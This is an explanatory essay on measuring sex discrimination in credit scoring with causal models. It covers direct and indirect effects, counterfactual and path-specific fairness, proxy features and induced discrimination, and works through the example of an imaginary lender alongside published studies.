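In the first equation, a person's sex (M) and everything else that affects housing (U), such as family savings, determine whether she owns a home. The second equation is the scorecard. Analysts often draw such a model as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Here they run from sex to housing and from housing to the score. The scorecard that uses sex also has an arrow directly from sex to the score.

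An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Ferreira (2019), in *Causality from the Point of View of Statistics*, describes it as fixing one input of a function while the remaining inputs vary as before. For example, setting M = 1 for everyone gives the rate of home ownership the town would have if all its residents were men.

A counterfactual concerns one person. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-Binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual three steps for calculating it. The analyst first infers the person's U from what is known about her, then changes her sex, and finally recalculates everything that depends on her sex.

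An attribution requires none of this, because it describes how a model turns features into scores. Anna's attributions for sex would be the same whether low pay kept women from buying homes or the lender's advertisements attracted more female tenants, but the causal effect of sex would differ. In the first case, sex affects the score through housing, but in the second it has no effect, because women in the town are as likely as men to own homes.

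The lender's file cannot show which case is true. As Ferreira explains, a probability distribution contains information only about correlation, so a causal model also needs assumptions from outside the data about how the variables determine one another.

### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose that 40 per cent of women and 60 per cent of men own homes, that sex causes the whole difference, and that employment and debts do not depend on sex. Suppose also that no third factor influences both sex and housing, and that the lender attracts typical women and typical men. We can then infer from the men's rate that 60 per cent of the women would have owned homes if they had been men.

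Let f(m, h) be the score of an applicant with recorded sex m and housing h. Let H(0) be the housing she would have as a woman and H(1) the housing she would have as a man. Then:

- direct effect = average of f(1, H(0)) − f(0, H(0))
- indirect effect = average of f(0, H(1)) − f(0, H(0))

The analyst measures the direct effect of sex by changing only the sex that the scorecard receives, and the indirect effect by changing only the housing, from what it would be for a woman to what it would be for a man.

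The blind scorecard does not use m, so the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 30 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 6 points. On the sex-using scorecard, the direct effect is the 15 points for being a man and the indirect effect is 15 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 3 points.

| | Women's average | Men's average | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind scorecard | 60 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Sex-using scorecard | 54 | 72 | 15 | 3 |

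The scorecard that uses sex has the smaller indirect effect because it gives fewer points for a home. A lender that reported only the indirect effect would therefore look better with this scorecard, even though it openly penalises women.

On average scores, the two effects add up to the gap between men and women. On decisions they may not. As before, 80 per cent of applicants have steady jobs and 60 per cent have no other debts, and the two are unrelated. The sex-using scorecard then approves the following shares:

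| Sex given to the scorecard | Share who own homes | Share approved |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 40% | 48% |
| Woman | 60% | 48% |
| Man | 40% | 65.6% |
| Man | 60% | 74.4% |

The total gap is 26.4 percentage points, of which the direct effect accounts for 17.6. The indirect effect is 0, because owning a home never changes a woman's result on this scorecard. The remaining 8.8 points appear only when an applicant is scored as a man and also has a man's chance of owning a home.

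Researchers' definitions of the indirect effect differ in how they treat this remainder. Chiappa (2019), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, uses the definition above. An earlier version of the paper, by Chiappa and Gillam (2018), instead compares f(1, H(1)) with f(1, H(0)), which gives 8.8 points. A lender asked for the indirect effect of sex on approvals could truthfully answer either 0 or 8.8, so it should also state which definition it used.

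Both papers distinguish these "natural" effects from a "controlled" direct effect, for which the analyst fixes everyone's housing at the same value. If nobody owned a home, the sex-using scorecard would approve 48 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men. If everybody did, it would approve 48 per cent of women and 92 per cent of men. The controlled direct effect is therefore 0 points in the first case and 44 in the second. An auditor who tested this scorecard only on tenants like Anna would find no effect of sex on any decision.

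### Would Anna have got the loan as a man?

Averages do not show what would have happened to Anna if she had been a man. On the blind scorecard, she would have got the loan if she had then owned a home, but not otherwise. The same is true on the sex-using scorecard, where a man with her job and debts scores 60 if he owns a home and 45 if he does not. So on either scorecard, her chance of getting the loan as a man depends on the chance that a woman who does not own a home would have owned one as a man.

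Out of every 100 women, 40 own homes and 60 do not. If all 100 had been men, 60 of them would have owned homes. At most 40 of those 60 already own homes as women, so at least 20 women have no home but would have had one as men. The number is at most 60, because only 60 women have no home.

Anna is one of those 60 women. The chance that she would own a home if she were a man is x/60, which can be anywhere from one third (20/60) to certainty (60/60). Knowing her job and debts does not narrow this range, because the rates of 40 and 60 per cent also hold among applicants with the same job and debts.

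An analyst can get a single number only by adding an assumption about how the housing each person would have as a woman relates to the housing the same person would have as a man.

| Assumption | Women without homes who would gain one (of 60) | Women with homes who would lose one (of 40) | Anna's chance of a home as a man |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a man never costs anyone a home | 20 | 0 | 1/3 |
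| Housing as a man is unrelated to housing as a woman | 36 | 16 | 3/5 |
| Everyone's housing would be reversed | 60 | 40 | 1 |

All three assumptions fit the same records. The first is the most natural if women own fewer homes only because employers pay them less. It is less convincing if some women own homes because they kept the family house after a divorce, and might not have kept it if they had been men. The third is far-fetched, but collecting more loan applications could not rule it out.

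Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* that the data contain each person's features under one sex, never under both. A lender can therefore know that sex lowers women's approval rate without knowing which women, or even how many people, it affects. On the blind scorecard, men's approval rate is 8.8 percentage points above women's. Depending on the assumption, changing applicants' sex would change the decision for as few as 8.8 per cent of them or as many as 44 per cent, including some who would be approved as women but refused as men.

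Chikahara and colleagues propose training models to keep this share low. They cannot measure it, so they penalise an upper limit on it that they can calculate from the approval rates alone. If p₀ and p₁ are the approval rates everyone would have as women and as men, the limit is

2 × [p₁(1 − p₀) + p₀(1 − p₁)]

This gives a limit of 85 per cent for the blind scorecard. The formula is correct, but it is a poor guide to ordinary lending. The limit would be 100 per cent even for a lender that approved half its applicants and ignored everything connected with sex. It gets close to zero only when a lender approves almost everyone or almost no one, so a lender could not use it to reassure Anna. Chikahara and colleagues report that their method made fairer predictions than earlier ones, but with slightly lower accuracy.

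### Counterfactual fairness

The definition of fairness closest to Anna's question is counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues introduced in 2017. In the notation of *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022), a decision Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other sex a′. Here A is the applicant's sex, X is her other features and U is everything unrecorded about her. The left-hand side is the chance of decision y given her actual sex, and the right-hand side is the chance of the same decision if her sex had been different and its effects had followed.

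The blind scorecard fails this test for Anna because her chance of a loan is zero as a woman but would be at least one third as a man. The analyst can be sure of this without knowing her exact chance as a man.

A lender can pass the test by using only features that sex does not affect. In the example, the lender could drop housing and score applicants by 30E + 40D. If it kept the pass mark at 60, it would accept only people with both a steady job and no debts, which is 48 per cent of each sex. Women's approval rate would fall from 65.6 per cent, and Bea would lose her loan. With a pass mark of 30, the lender would approve 92 per cent of each sex, including Anna and Bea. Both pass marks satisfy counterfactual fairness, so the criterion does not determine how many loans a lender should make.

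Chiappa suggests correcting the affected features instead of dropping them. In the simplest version, each person's housing value is the average for their sex plus a personal remainder. Women average 0.4, so Anna, who has no home and therefore a value of 0, has a remainder of −0.4. Adding this remainder to the men's average of 0.6 gives her a corrected value of 0.2, and her score rises from 30 to 36.

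The same correction gives every woman six extra points. Women and men then have the same average score, but no decision changes, because no woman's original score was from 54 to 59. The gap in approvals remains 8.8 points. A lender could truthfully report that it had removed the whole indirect effect on scores and still refuse the same women.

Housing is also a yes-or-no feature here, so it can't have a value of one fifth. For such features, Chiappa uses a more complex model with a hidden variable behind each person's record, and averages the decision over that variable's likely values. This avoids fractional values, but where Anna falls between one third and one then depends on the model's assumptions about the hidden variable.

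### Correcting only the unfair routes

Counterfactual fairness treats every effect of sex on a lender's decision as unfair. Chiappa objects that some of these effects may be fair, and gives the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. In the version of the data that Chiappa and Gillam use, which covers 4,526 applicants, the university admitted 45.5 per cent of the men and 30.4 per cent of the women. Women applied more often to departments that turned most people away, and the gap disappeared within departments. Chiappa considers it acceptable, as far as the university is concerned, for sex to affect admission through the choice of department, but not for the university to treat a woman differently from a man with the same qualifications who applied to the same department.

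Under path-specific counterfactual fairness, a decision about a woman is fair if it would have been the same had her sex been changed to male along the unfair routes and left unchanged along the others. The blind scorecard is unfair to Anna if both the direct route from sex and the route through housing are unfair, but it is fair to everyone if only the direct route is unfair.

Chiappa and Gillam applied this idea to the German Credit data. Their causal graph has five parts:

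| Part of the graph | Contents | Treatment of the effect of sex |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | The protected attribute | Direct effect on risk removed |
| Age | Age | Not corrected |
| Financial status | Checking account, savings, housing | Effect through these removed |
| Loan | Amount and repayment duration | Left as it is |
| Credit risk | Good or bad | The outcome to predict |

The graph contains housing but not employment or other instalment plans, so it covers only one of the three routes in this section's title. Chiappa and Gillam also do not argue for their choice of unfair routes. They write only that they "would like to remove" the effect through financial status.

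After 8,000 training steps, predictions with and without the correction were both right for 76 per cent of the 300 test applicants. This is weak evidence that fairness can be achieved without losing accuracy, because the hidden variables hardly differed between applicants recorded as women and those recorded as men, so there was little to correct. The file's errors about sex also make the small difference between the groups hard to interpret.

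Their decision to leave the loan's amount and duration alone is also open to question. Majumdar and colleagues point out that lenders, not borrowers, control the terms of a loan. Suppose a bank gave women shorter loans with higher instalments, and more women defaulted as a result. A model trained on those loans would associate default with short loans or with women, and the effect of the bank's discrimination would look like a characteristic of its customers. Majumdar and colleagues therefore separate an applicant's circumstances from the terms the lender sets, and measure both the direct effect of sex on those terms and its effect through the applicant's circumstances.

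Later researchers have reused the graph with small changes. *VACA* (2021), a paper on a method for answering counterfactual questions, describes the loan part as credit amount and "repayment history" instead of repayment duration. This changes the question from whether a lender may count the length of a woman's loan to whether it may count her past failures to repay.

### Two causal models, one set of applicants

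The experiment by Álvarez described earlier, in which two simulated credit officers disagree about 65 of 300 applicants, also starts from this graph. Only the first officer's model has an arrow directly from sex to credit risk.

The officers also disagree about what sex causes. In another simulation, Álvarez set every applicant's sex first to female and then to male, keeping their other inferred circumstances the same. Being female lowered the approval rate by 15 points in the first model and raised it by about 4 points in the second.

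The records give almost no reason to prefer either model. The first scores 0.563 at ranking good risks above bad ones and the second scores 0.555, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The estimated strength of the disputed arrow is 0.383 in log odds, but a value two standard errors lower is 0.003, which is practically the same as having no arrow. In a separate test, Álvarez gave both officers the same graph but set the arrow's strength to 0.383 for one and 0.003 for the other. When every applicant was male, the predicted probabilities differed by roughly eight percentage points.

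Both models are barely better than guessing, and a more accurate pair might agree more often, but accuracy would not necessarily settle the dispute. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, gives an example of two causal graphs that produce exactly the same data but lead to different conclusions about fairness. The same problem arises with the two explanations for the shortage of female homeowners among the imaginary lender's applicants. The blind scorecard has an indirect effect of 6 points if women's low pay is responsible and 0 if the lender's advertising is, although every row of the file could be the same in both cases.

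Kilbertus responds to this problem with tools for testing how much a fairness verdict depends on the causal graph being right. The analyst supposes that an unrecorded factor influences several variables at once, and calculates how unfair the model could become as that influence grows. A lender that defended its decisions with a causal graph would be more credible if it also reported this range of possible unfairness.

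### Dividing a gap in mortgage refusals

In *Decomposing Discrimination*, Rajamanickam (2026) tried to measure the direct and indirect effects of race on real lending decisions. An analyst could compare women and men in the same way and would face the same difficulties.

The data cover 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 by white applicants and 6,744 by Black applicants. Lenders refused 9.5 per cent of the white applicants and 17.0 per cent of the Black applicants. Rajamanickam considered four factors through which race could affect refusal: the ratio of an applicant's debts to income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, income, and credit score.

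Finding the direct effect would ideally require knowing what a Black applicant's finances would have been if the applicant had been white, which is as hard to answer as the question about Anna's home. Rajamanickam instead draws finances at random from white applicants in similar neighbourhoods and compares the refusal rates that Black and white applicants would have with those finances. The indirect effect is the change in Black applicants' refusal rate when their finances are drawn from other Black applicants instead of white ones. These "interventional" effects describe groups, so they do not depend on how one person's life as a Black applicant would relate to the same person's life as a white applicant.

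| Effect on the refusal rate | Estimate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.9 | 0.1 to 3.6 |
| Indirect | 6.1 | 4.1 to 8.0 |
| Total | 7.9 | not given |

In a sample of 30,000 applications, an estimated 77 per cent or so of the gap is indirect. Debt relative to income contributes most (2.4 points), followed by credit score (1.6), income (1.4) and the relative size of the loan (0.7).

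Rajamanickam assumes that race is as good as random once neighbourhood characteristics are known, and claims that the method still works if unrecorded factors, such as inherited wealth, influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. The proof does not support this claim, because it replaces the refusal rate that applicants would have if they were given certain finances with the rate among applicants who actually have those finances. These rates can differ if people with low debts also tend to have rich parents whose wealth reassures the lender.

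Another weakness is that the public data do not include credit scores. Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved applicants and from the stated reasons for refusal for everyone else. Someone refused for poor credit therefore gets a low score because of the refusal, and the study then uses that score to help explain the refusal. This makes the division between direct and indirect effects unreliable, and the direction of the error is unclear.

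Even if the division is right, the direct effect includes everything outside the four routes that affects refusals and differs by race, such as savings, so it is not necessarily discrimination by lenders. Rajamanickam calculates that an unrecorded factor could explain away the whole direct estimate if it were associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68. The paper nonetheless equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact. Equating the indirect effect with disparate impact is also too simple, because disparate impact requires that the lender lack a sufficient justification, and no estimate of the gap can establish that.

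The same study shows how an attribution can differ from an effect. Rajamanickam trained a boosted-tree model to predict the refusals. Its SHAP attributions assigned 0.8 points to race, less than half of the estimated direct effect. Rajamanickam concludes that SHAP understates discrimination. A simpler explanation is that the two numbers measure different things. The attribution describes how the model uses race to predict refusals, while the direct effect estimates how the lenders responded to race.

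The imaginary lender is easier to study because anyone who can read its scorecard knows exactly how sex and housing affect the score, and no hidden factor can intervene at that stage. The direct effect of sex is therefore known with certainty, and only the effect of sex on housing requires research outside the lender.

### Which routes are the lender's responsibility?

A causal model can show how much of the gap between men and women in credit decisions passes through income or housing, but not whether the lender should be held responsible for it. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, notes that path-specific methods require someone to identify which routes are fair and which are unfair. That choice settles much of the disagreement about a lender's duties before anything is calculated.

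Suppose that fewer women own homes in Anna's town because employers pay them less than men for the same work. One view is that the lender need only treat women and men with the same finances alike. The lender does not set wages, and a borrower with less money is more likely to default, whatever the reason for her low pay. Giving her a loan she cannot repay would leave her worse off. Rajamanickam takes a similar position on remedies, arguing that if most of a gap is indirect, changing the model is less useful than addressing unequal wealth, revising underwriting guidelines or investing in poorer communities.

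The opposing view is that a lender that relies on the results of wage discrimination harms the victims of that discrimination a second time. *Causal Interventions for Fairness* (2018) describes counterfactual fairness as predicting loan defaults without using information about unfair events. Chiappa and Isaac (2019), in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, similarly locate unfairness in the process that produced the data, which means that the data can be unfair before any lender uses them.

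Both views have awkward consequences. If the lender is responsible only for what it caused, it could use any feature in its scoring, however strongly discrimination elsewhere had shaped that feature. If it must remove every effect of unfair events, it has to ignore real differences in people's ability to repay, and either charge other customers more to cover the extra defaults or lend less.

Business necessity offers a compromise, and researchers have tried to make it measurable. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) proposes a "path-specific excess loss", the increase in a model's prediction error when it can no longer use the effect of sex along a particular route. The lender would have little justification for keeping the effect through housing if removing it hardly increased the error, and a stronger case if the error rose sharply. Someone must still decide how much extra error to accept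 in order to approve more women.

It also matters who created the difference between men and women. Lenders set the terms of past loans, so they have the weakest excuse for relying on differences in those terms. Income differences mostly arise elsewhere, and a lender can reasonably say that it needs to know whether an applicant can afford the instalments. Housing falls between the two. People usually need a mortgage to buy a home, and before 1974 American lenders typically demanded a male co-signer from women. A lender that marks Anna down for not owning a home may therefore be relying on a disadvantage that lenders helped to create.

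A similar distinction arises in hiring. Chikahara and colleagues discuss physically demanding jobs, for which they think rejecting someone for lack of strength is sometimes fair, even though sex affects strength. They suggest that it may be unfair for sex to affect the decision through an applicant's number of children, because an employer might reject women who could have children. The difference depends on what the job requires and what employers owe their staff, neither of which appears in the causal graph.

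### Can sex be a cause at all?

Every calculation so far treats sex and housing as separate variables. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this is a mistake, because many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann criticize modularity, the assumption that an analyst can change one arrow in a causal graph and leave the others intact. To separate the direct effect of sex from its effect through housing, the analyst has to imagine women owning homes as often as men while everything else about being a woman stays the same. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to trying to find the effect of being Catholic apart from any belief in the resurrection or attendance at Mass. These beliefs and practices help make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than being effects of it.

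They also argue that the separation removes what makes sex discrimination wrong. If an admissions officer rejected applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them, the decision would be irrational or unkind, but it would not be like rejecting women, because earlobes do not affect how people are educated, paid or treated. If they did, having attached earlobes would become a social status, and people would have reason to forbid discrimination based on it. An analysis that removes all the disadvantages connected with being a woman, and then looks for the effect of what remains, therefore leaves out the reason that effect would matter.

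On this view, how the lender would treat women in a town where they owned as many homes as men is not obviously relevant to whether it treats them fairly in Anna's town. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann hold that we first have to describe what being a woman involves in a particular society, and then argue about which ways of acting on that are wrong. They do not conclude that every lender that scores housing discriminates against women.

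Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main objection is that sex and its supposed effects are not separate things. They accept that one can imagine changing a single person's beliefs or record. Some defenders of causal models reply that sex can be a cause even if nobody can change it in an experiment, but this does not answer the main objection. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann cite several of these defenders, including Clark and Madelyn Glymour, who wrote the 2014 commentary "Race and Sex Are Causes".

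A better reply is to choose a narrower cause, namely perceived or recorded sex. Kilbertus observes that reports of discrimination often refer to people's "perceived" membership of a group, and treats what a protected attribute means in a causal model as a question analysts have to address. A lender responds to what an officer believes about an applicant's sex or to what the file records, not to everything that being a woman involves. The entry for sex in Anna's file is plainly separate from her housing, and anyone can change it without changing her life.

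If recorded sex is treated as the cause, it definitely has a direct effect of 15 points, in men's favour, on the scorecard that uses it. This is true whatever the points mean, though Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection still applies to their meaning. If the lender derived the points from past loans, they may reflect differences in pay, savings and family duties that the other features missed, and those differences are what make being a woman a social disadvantage.

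Changing the sex on Anna's application cannot give her a home, so recorded sex has no indirect effect through housing. To study an effect through housing, an analyst would need to look at earlier occasions when someone responded to her sex. One could ask whether Anna would own a home if the employers who set her pay, or a mortgage lender, had believed she was a man. These questions are clearer than asking what her whole life would have been like as a man, and researchers can investigate parts of them by sending employers or lenders matched applications under male and female names. The answers are not in the credit file, which records that Anna has no home but not who turned her down when she tried to buy one.

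## What happens when sex is left out of the data?

Goldman Sachs responded to the Apple Card complaints by saying "we do not know your gender or marital status", according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. Removing sex from the data before fitting a model keeps it from being an input, but the remaining features may then act as proxies for sex and take on the weight it would have had.

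### How housing picks up the weight of sex

Suppose the imaginary lender has used the sex-using scorecard for years and now wants one that does not receive sex. An analyst takes the file of old scores, deletes the column for sex and fits a new scorecard by linear regression. As before, half the applicants are men, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women own homes, and jobs and debts are unrelated to sex or housing. The weights for jobs and debts therefore stay the same, and the rest of the old score is

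b₀ + b₁H + b₂M

where b₁ and b₂ are both 15. Housing helps to predict sex, because more men own homes. The best linear prediction is

M = c + dH + r

Here c is the share of men among people without homes (0.4), d is the amount by which that share is higher among homeowners (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2), and r is the part of M that housing cannot predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

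(b₀ + b₂c) + (b₁ + b₂d)H + b₂r

The last term becomes part of the regression's error, because r is unrelated to any remaining feature. The weight on housing becomes b₁ + b₂d = 15 + 15 × 0.2 = 18. Statisticians call the extra 3 points omitted-variable bias. The new scorecard is 6 + 30E + 40D + 18H.

Deleting sex still removes most of the gap between the sexes. Men's average lead over women falls from 18 points to 3.6. Of this, 3 points come from the 15 that housing was already worth, and only 0.6 from the extra 3 it is worth now. Bea's score rises from 45 to 54, but the lender still refuses her. A man with the same record falls from 60 to 54, so the lender now refuses him too.

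In the town where every man owns a home and no woman does, c is 0 and d is 1. Housing then gets 15 + 15 = 30 points, and the new scorecard is identical to the blind scorecard.

The same algebra works with many features. On average, the share of the 15-point gap that returns through proxies equals R², the share of the variation in sex that a linear model can explain from the other features. R² is 0.04 in the first case (0.6 out of 15) and 1 in the segregated town.

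### How well can credit data predict sex?

Features can reveal sex in combination even if none is a good proxy for it alone. Suppose that women in some town own homes exactly when they have steady jobs, and men exactly when they do not. If half of each sex have steady jobs, half of each sex also own homes, so knowing only one of these facts does not help predict a person's sex. Knowing both is enough to determine it, because anyone with both a steady job and a home, or with neither, is a woman, and everyone else is a man. A decision tree can use this pattern by splitting applicants by employment and then by housing, but a plain scorecard cannot because it adds separate points for each feature.

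Patterns in real data are much less tidy. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict gender from the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a model, given one random woman and one random man, correctly tells which is which. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The best of their twelve set-ups scored 0.65.

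This is a weak way to identify a person's sex. If the predictions for women and men followed bell curves of equal width, and half the customers were men, an AUC of 0.65 would mean guessing correctly about 61 per cent of the time. R² would be about 0.07, so proxies would restore about one point of a 15-point penalty. But an AUC of 0.65 is not negligible by the standards of credit. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUC of only 0.665 for predicting default from the full set of features used by a large American online lender.

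The abstract of the Taiwan study attributes the 0.65 to "purely non-sensitive and financial features", but the set-ups that included age and marital status, whose use American law restricts, did better than those with financial data alone. The strongest financial predictors were the customer's credit limit and most recent bill.

A lender with more data can predict gender much more accurately. Stephanie Kelley and colleagues, in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (2022), simulated lending with a large dataset from the lender Home Credit. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they could predict an applicant's gender from the other features with up to 91 per cent accuracy. That accuracy would be enough to restore at least two thirds of a penalty, or 10 of the 15 points, in a pool that was half men.

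Lenders often sort features into green, yellow and red lists by how closely each one correlates with a protected attribute. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), which proposes a common criterion for such proxies, notes that it is unclear where to set the thresholds. Lists that rate features one at a time would also miss the combination of job and home described above.

### Predicting repayment or revealing sex

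A feature can correlate with sex and still justify its full weight in a credit score. In a Federal Reserve study, Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010) ask whether such a feature predicts repayment among women and among men separately, or only because it indicates a person's sex.

An analyst can separate housing's own predictive value from its value as a proxy for sex by fitting the model to women alone. Sex does not vary among them, so none of the points for housing can come from its link with sex. In the imaginary lender's file, the model gives 15 points for owning a home when fitted to women alone, and 18 when fitted to both sexes with sex left out of the data. One sixth of the 18 points therefore comes from what housing reveals about sex. The test fails in the segregated town because no woman there owns a home, so the analyst cannot compare women who own homes with women who don't.

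Avery and colleagues combined a national sample of credit records with demographic data and found no evidence that credit history scores worked as a surrogate for race or gender. They found a limited effect for age, which lowered older people's scores. This is good evidence about scores built from credit history, but it does not show whether scores would become a surrogate for gender if a lender added hundreds of other facts.

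Some of those facts have no obvious connection with repayment. Schmidt and Stephens (2019), in *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, discuss a German online shop whose customers were 30 per cent less likely to default if their email address contained their name. One possible reason is that many were using a work address, which showed that they had a job. If so, an employed person with a different kind of address would lose points for seeming unemployed, and a notice that gave the address as the reason would not explain why it mattered. A proxy for sex causes the same kind of error. Under the refitted scorecard, a man without a home loses 3 points because most people without homes are women.

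It also matters whether the model uses the information. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) defines a proxy as a part of a model that both correlates closely with the protected attribute and influences the model's results. The Taiwan study shows at most the correlation. Its default models passed standard comparisons of outcomes for women and men. Navya and colleagues conclude that these tests overlooked hidden bias, but even if gender can be predicted from a file, a default model built from that file may not use that information.

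### Why a list of inputs says little about outcomes

In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) tested how much removing variables reduces differences in predictions between groups. They simulated mortgage borrowers from real applications in Boston, with about fifty variables each, and trained a model on 2,000 of them. Leaving out race hardly changed the differences in predicted default between white, Black and Hispanic borrowers. The differences shrank but persisted when they also removed the ten variables most correlated with race.

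The simulation assumed that race had no effect on default once the other variables were known. Proxies therefore had no separate effect of race to capture, and the remaining gaps came from differences in the borrowers' finances. The experiment shows that a regulator cannot tell from a list of permitted inputs how different the outcomes will be, but it does not show that the model had reconstructed race.

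*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) also found unequal approval rates when sensitive attributes were left out. It studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression approved a marginalised subgroup at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. A neural network predicted default better (an AUC of 0.792, compared with 0.734) but approved the subgroup at only 0.58 times the rate of others. The subgroup is defined by a combination of ethnicity and social and economic position, so these figures are not evidence about women.

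Nor do they show how much of the disparity came from proxies. The more accurate model may have been better at identifying members of the subgroup, or at identifying risk that was more common among them. Reweighing, which changes how much each past case counts in the training data, raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered AUC by only 1.1 points (on a scale of 100). That suggests the lender could have reduced the disparity with little loss of accuracy, whatever caused it.

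### When leaving out sex hurts women

In the imaginary lender's file, deleting sex helps women because the old scorecard favoured men. Deleting it would hurt women if they repaid more reliably than men with the same record. For example, if an accurate score would give men 15 points fewer than women with the same record, a scorecard without sex would rate women about 7 points too low on average and men about 7 too high.

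INSEAD Knowledge explains the results of Kelley and colleagues with an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five, while a man with three years is too risky. Most past borrowers are men, so a model without data on sex learns the rule that suits men and requires five years from everybody. It rejects creditworthy women, and the lender loses their business.

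In the simulation, removing gender increased discrimination nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25 per cent. The measure of discrimination was based on comparing the share of accepted women who repay with the share of accepted men who do. This measure is imperfect because the shares could differ even if a lender applied the same accurate cut-off to everyone, since more of one group could be far above it. We also can't tell from a ratio of 2.8 whether the original gap was large.

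Coots and colleagues avoided the first problem by comparing returns. A lender that prices each loan correctly for its risk should earn similar returns from women and men, even if one group defaults more often. The researchers examined 79,251 loans that an American online lender made in 2019 without using sex or race. The lender earned 9.1 per cent a year on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men, which suggests that it charged women too much for the risk they posed.

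Coots and colleagues also considered other explanations. The lender deliberately sought higher returns from riskier borrowers, but men were the riskier group, so this should have made loans to men more profitable. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not explain the gap either. A model the researchers trained on the lender's features, without sex or race, slightly overestimated women's risk. They could not check directly whether the lender's own risk score did the same, because the lender withheld it, but women defaulted less often than men who paid the same interest rate.

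Adding estimates of race and gender to the model corrected the error. The change would have raised women's approval rate by 1.5 percentage points and lowered men's by 0.5. Women's average interest rate would have stayed about the same, while men's would have risen by 0.3 points. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a model can become fairer to women with almost no change in measured accuracy. The researchers had to infer gender from first names, so the exact figures are uncertain.

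This is stronger evidence than the earlier simulation, because it uses actual repayments and the lender's full set of features. It covers only one lender, and mainly the price of loans rather than refusals. But it shows that a model that doesn't use sex can still treat women and men of equal risk differently.

### Induced discrimination

Removing a protected attribute changes the influence of permitted features associated with it. In *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022) call this induced discrimination. In their example, clerks set interest rates by salary and race, and ignore the applicant's neighbourhood. A model trained on those loans without race starts to use neighbourhood. For the imaginary lender, induced discrimination is the rise in the weight on housing from 15 to 18.

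Their remedy is to include sex when fitting the model and then average it out:

1. Fit the model with sex as an input.
2. Score each applicant once as a woman and once as a man.
3. Average the two scores, weighted by the shares of women and men in the data.

Anna scores 30 as a woman and 45 as a man, so her averaged score is 37.5. The calculation doesn't use her recorded sex. For a linear model, this is the method in Pope and Sydnor's *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). Grabowicz and colleagues extend it to other models and prove that, by their measure, it preserves the combined influence of the permitted features.

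| Scorecard | Formula | Men's average lead over women |
|---|---|---|
| Sex-using | 30E + 40D + 15H + 15M | 18 |
| Sex deleted before fitting | 6 + 30E + 40D + 18H | 3.6 |
| Sex included, then averaged out | 7.5 + 30E + 40D + 15H | 3 |
| Sex and housing both deleted | 15 + 30E + 40D | 0 |

In simulations, models fitted without the protected attribute relied more on a permitted feature as the feature's correlation with that attribute grew, while averaged models did not. Some methods designed to equalise outcomes also induced discrimination. In one simulation, they gave increasing influence to a feature that had no effect on the true outcome, because this helped balance the groups.

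Grabowicz and colleagues also tested their method on German Credit, where the faulty attribute again makes the results for women unreliable. Across their three real datasets, most rival methods produced smaller gaps between groups than averaging did, as expected, because averaging leaves in place any gap that comes from a feature's own predictive value. If past discrimination affected a feature such as salary, they advise correcting that feature first.

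Averaging cannot separate housing from sex in the segregated town, because the data there fit any split of the 30 points equally well. It also would not solve the problem Coots and colleagues found. If women are less likely to default than men with the same record, giving both the same score still overestimates women's risk.

### Do matched women and men get the same explanation?

Two applicants can get the same decision for different reasons. The lender described earlier accepts a woman if she has no other debts and a man if he owns a home. It refuses both Anna and a man with the same record, and the Shapley value of sex is zero for each. But under the same assumptions as before, Anna's explanation assigns −37.5 percentage points to her debts and −12.5 to her lack of a home, while the man's assigns −12.5 to his debts and −37.5 to his lack of a home. Comparing the two explanations reveals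 a difference in treatment that can't be seen from the flip test on Anna's decision or her Shapley value of zero for sex.

Popoola and Sheppard turn this idea into a test in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (May 2026). They match each applicant with a real person of the other sex who had the same outcome in the data and similar values for chosen financial features. They then compare the two people's attributions, which they calculate using integrated gradients. This method adds up how the score responds as the features move from a baseline to the applicant's values.

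On the German Credit dataset, an ordinary neural network gave about 68 per cent of applicants the same decision as their match but for different reasons. Under three methods meant to make outcomes fair, the share rose to about 90 per cent. When the researchers trained the network to give matched people similar explanations, the share fell to 17 per cent.

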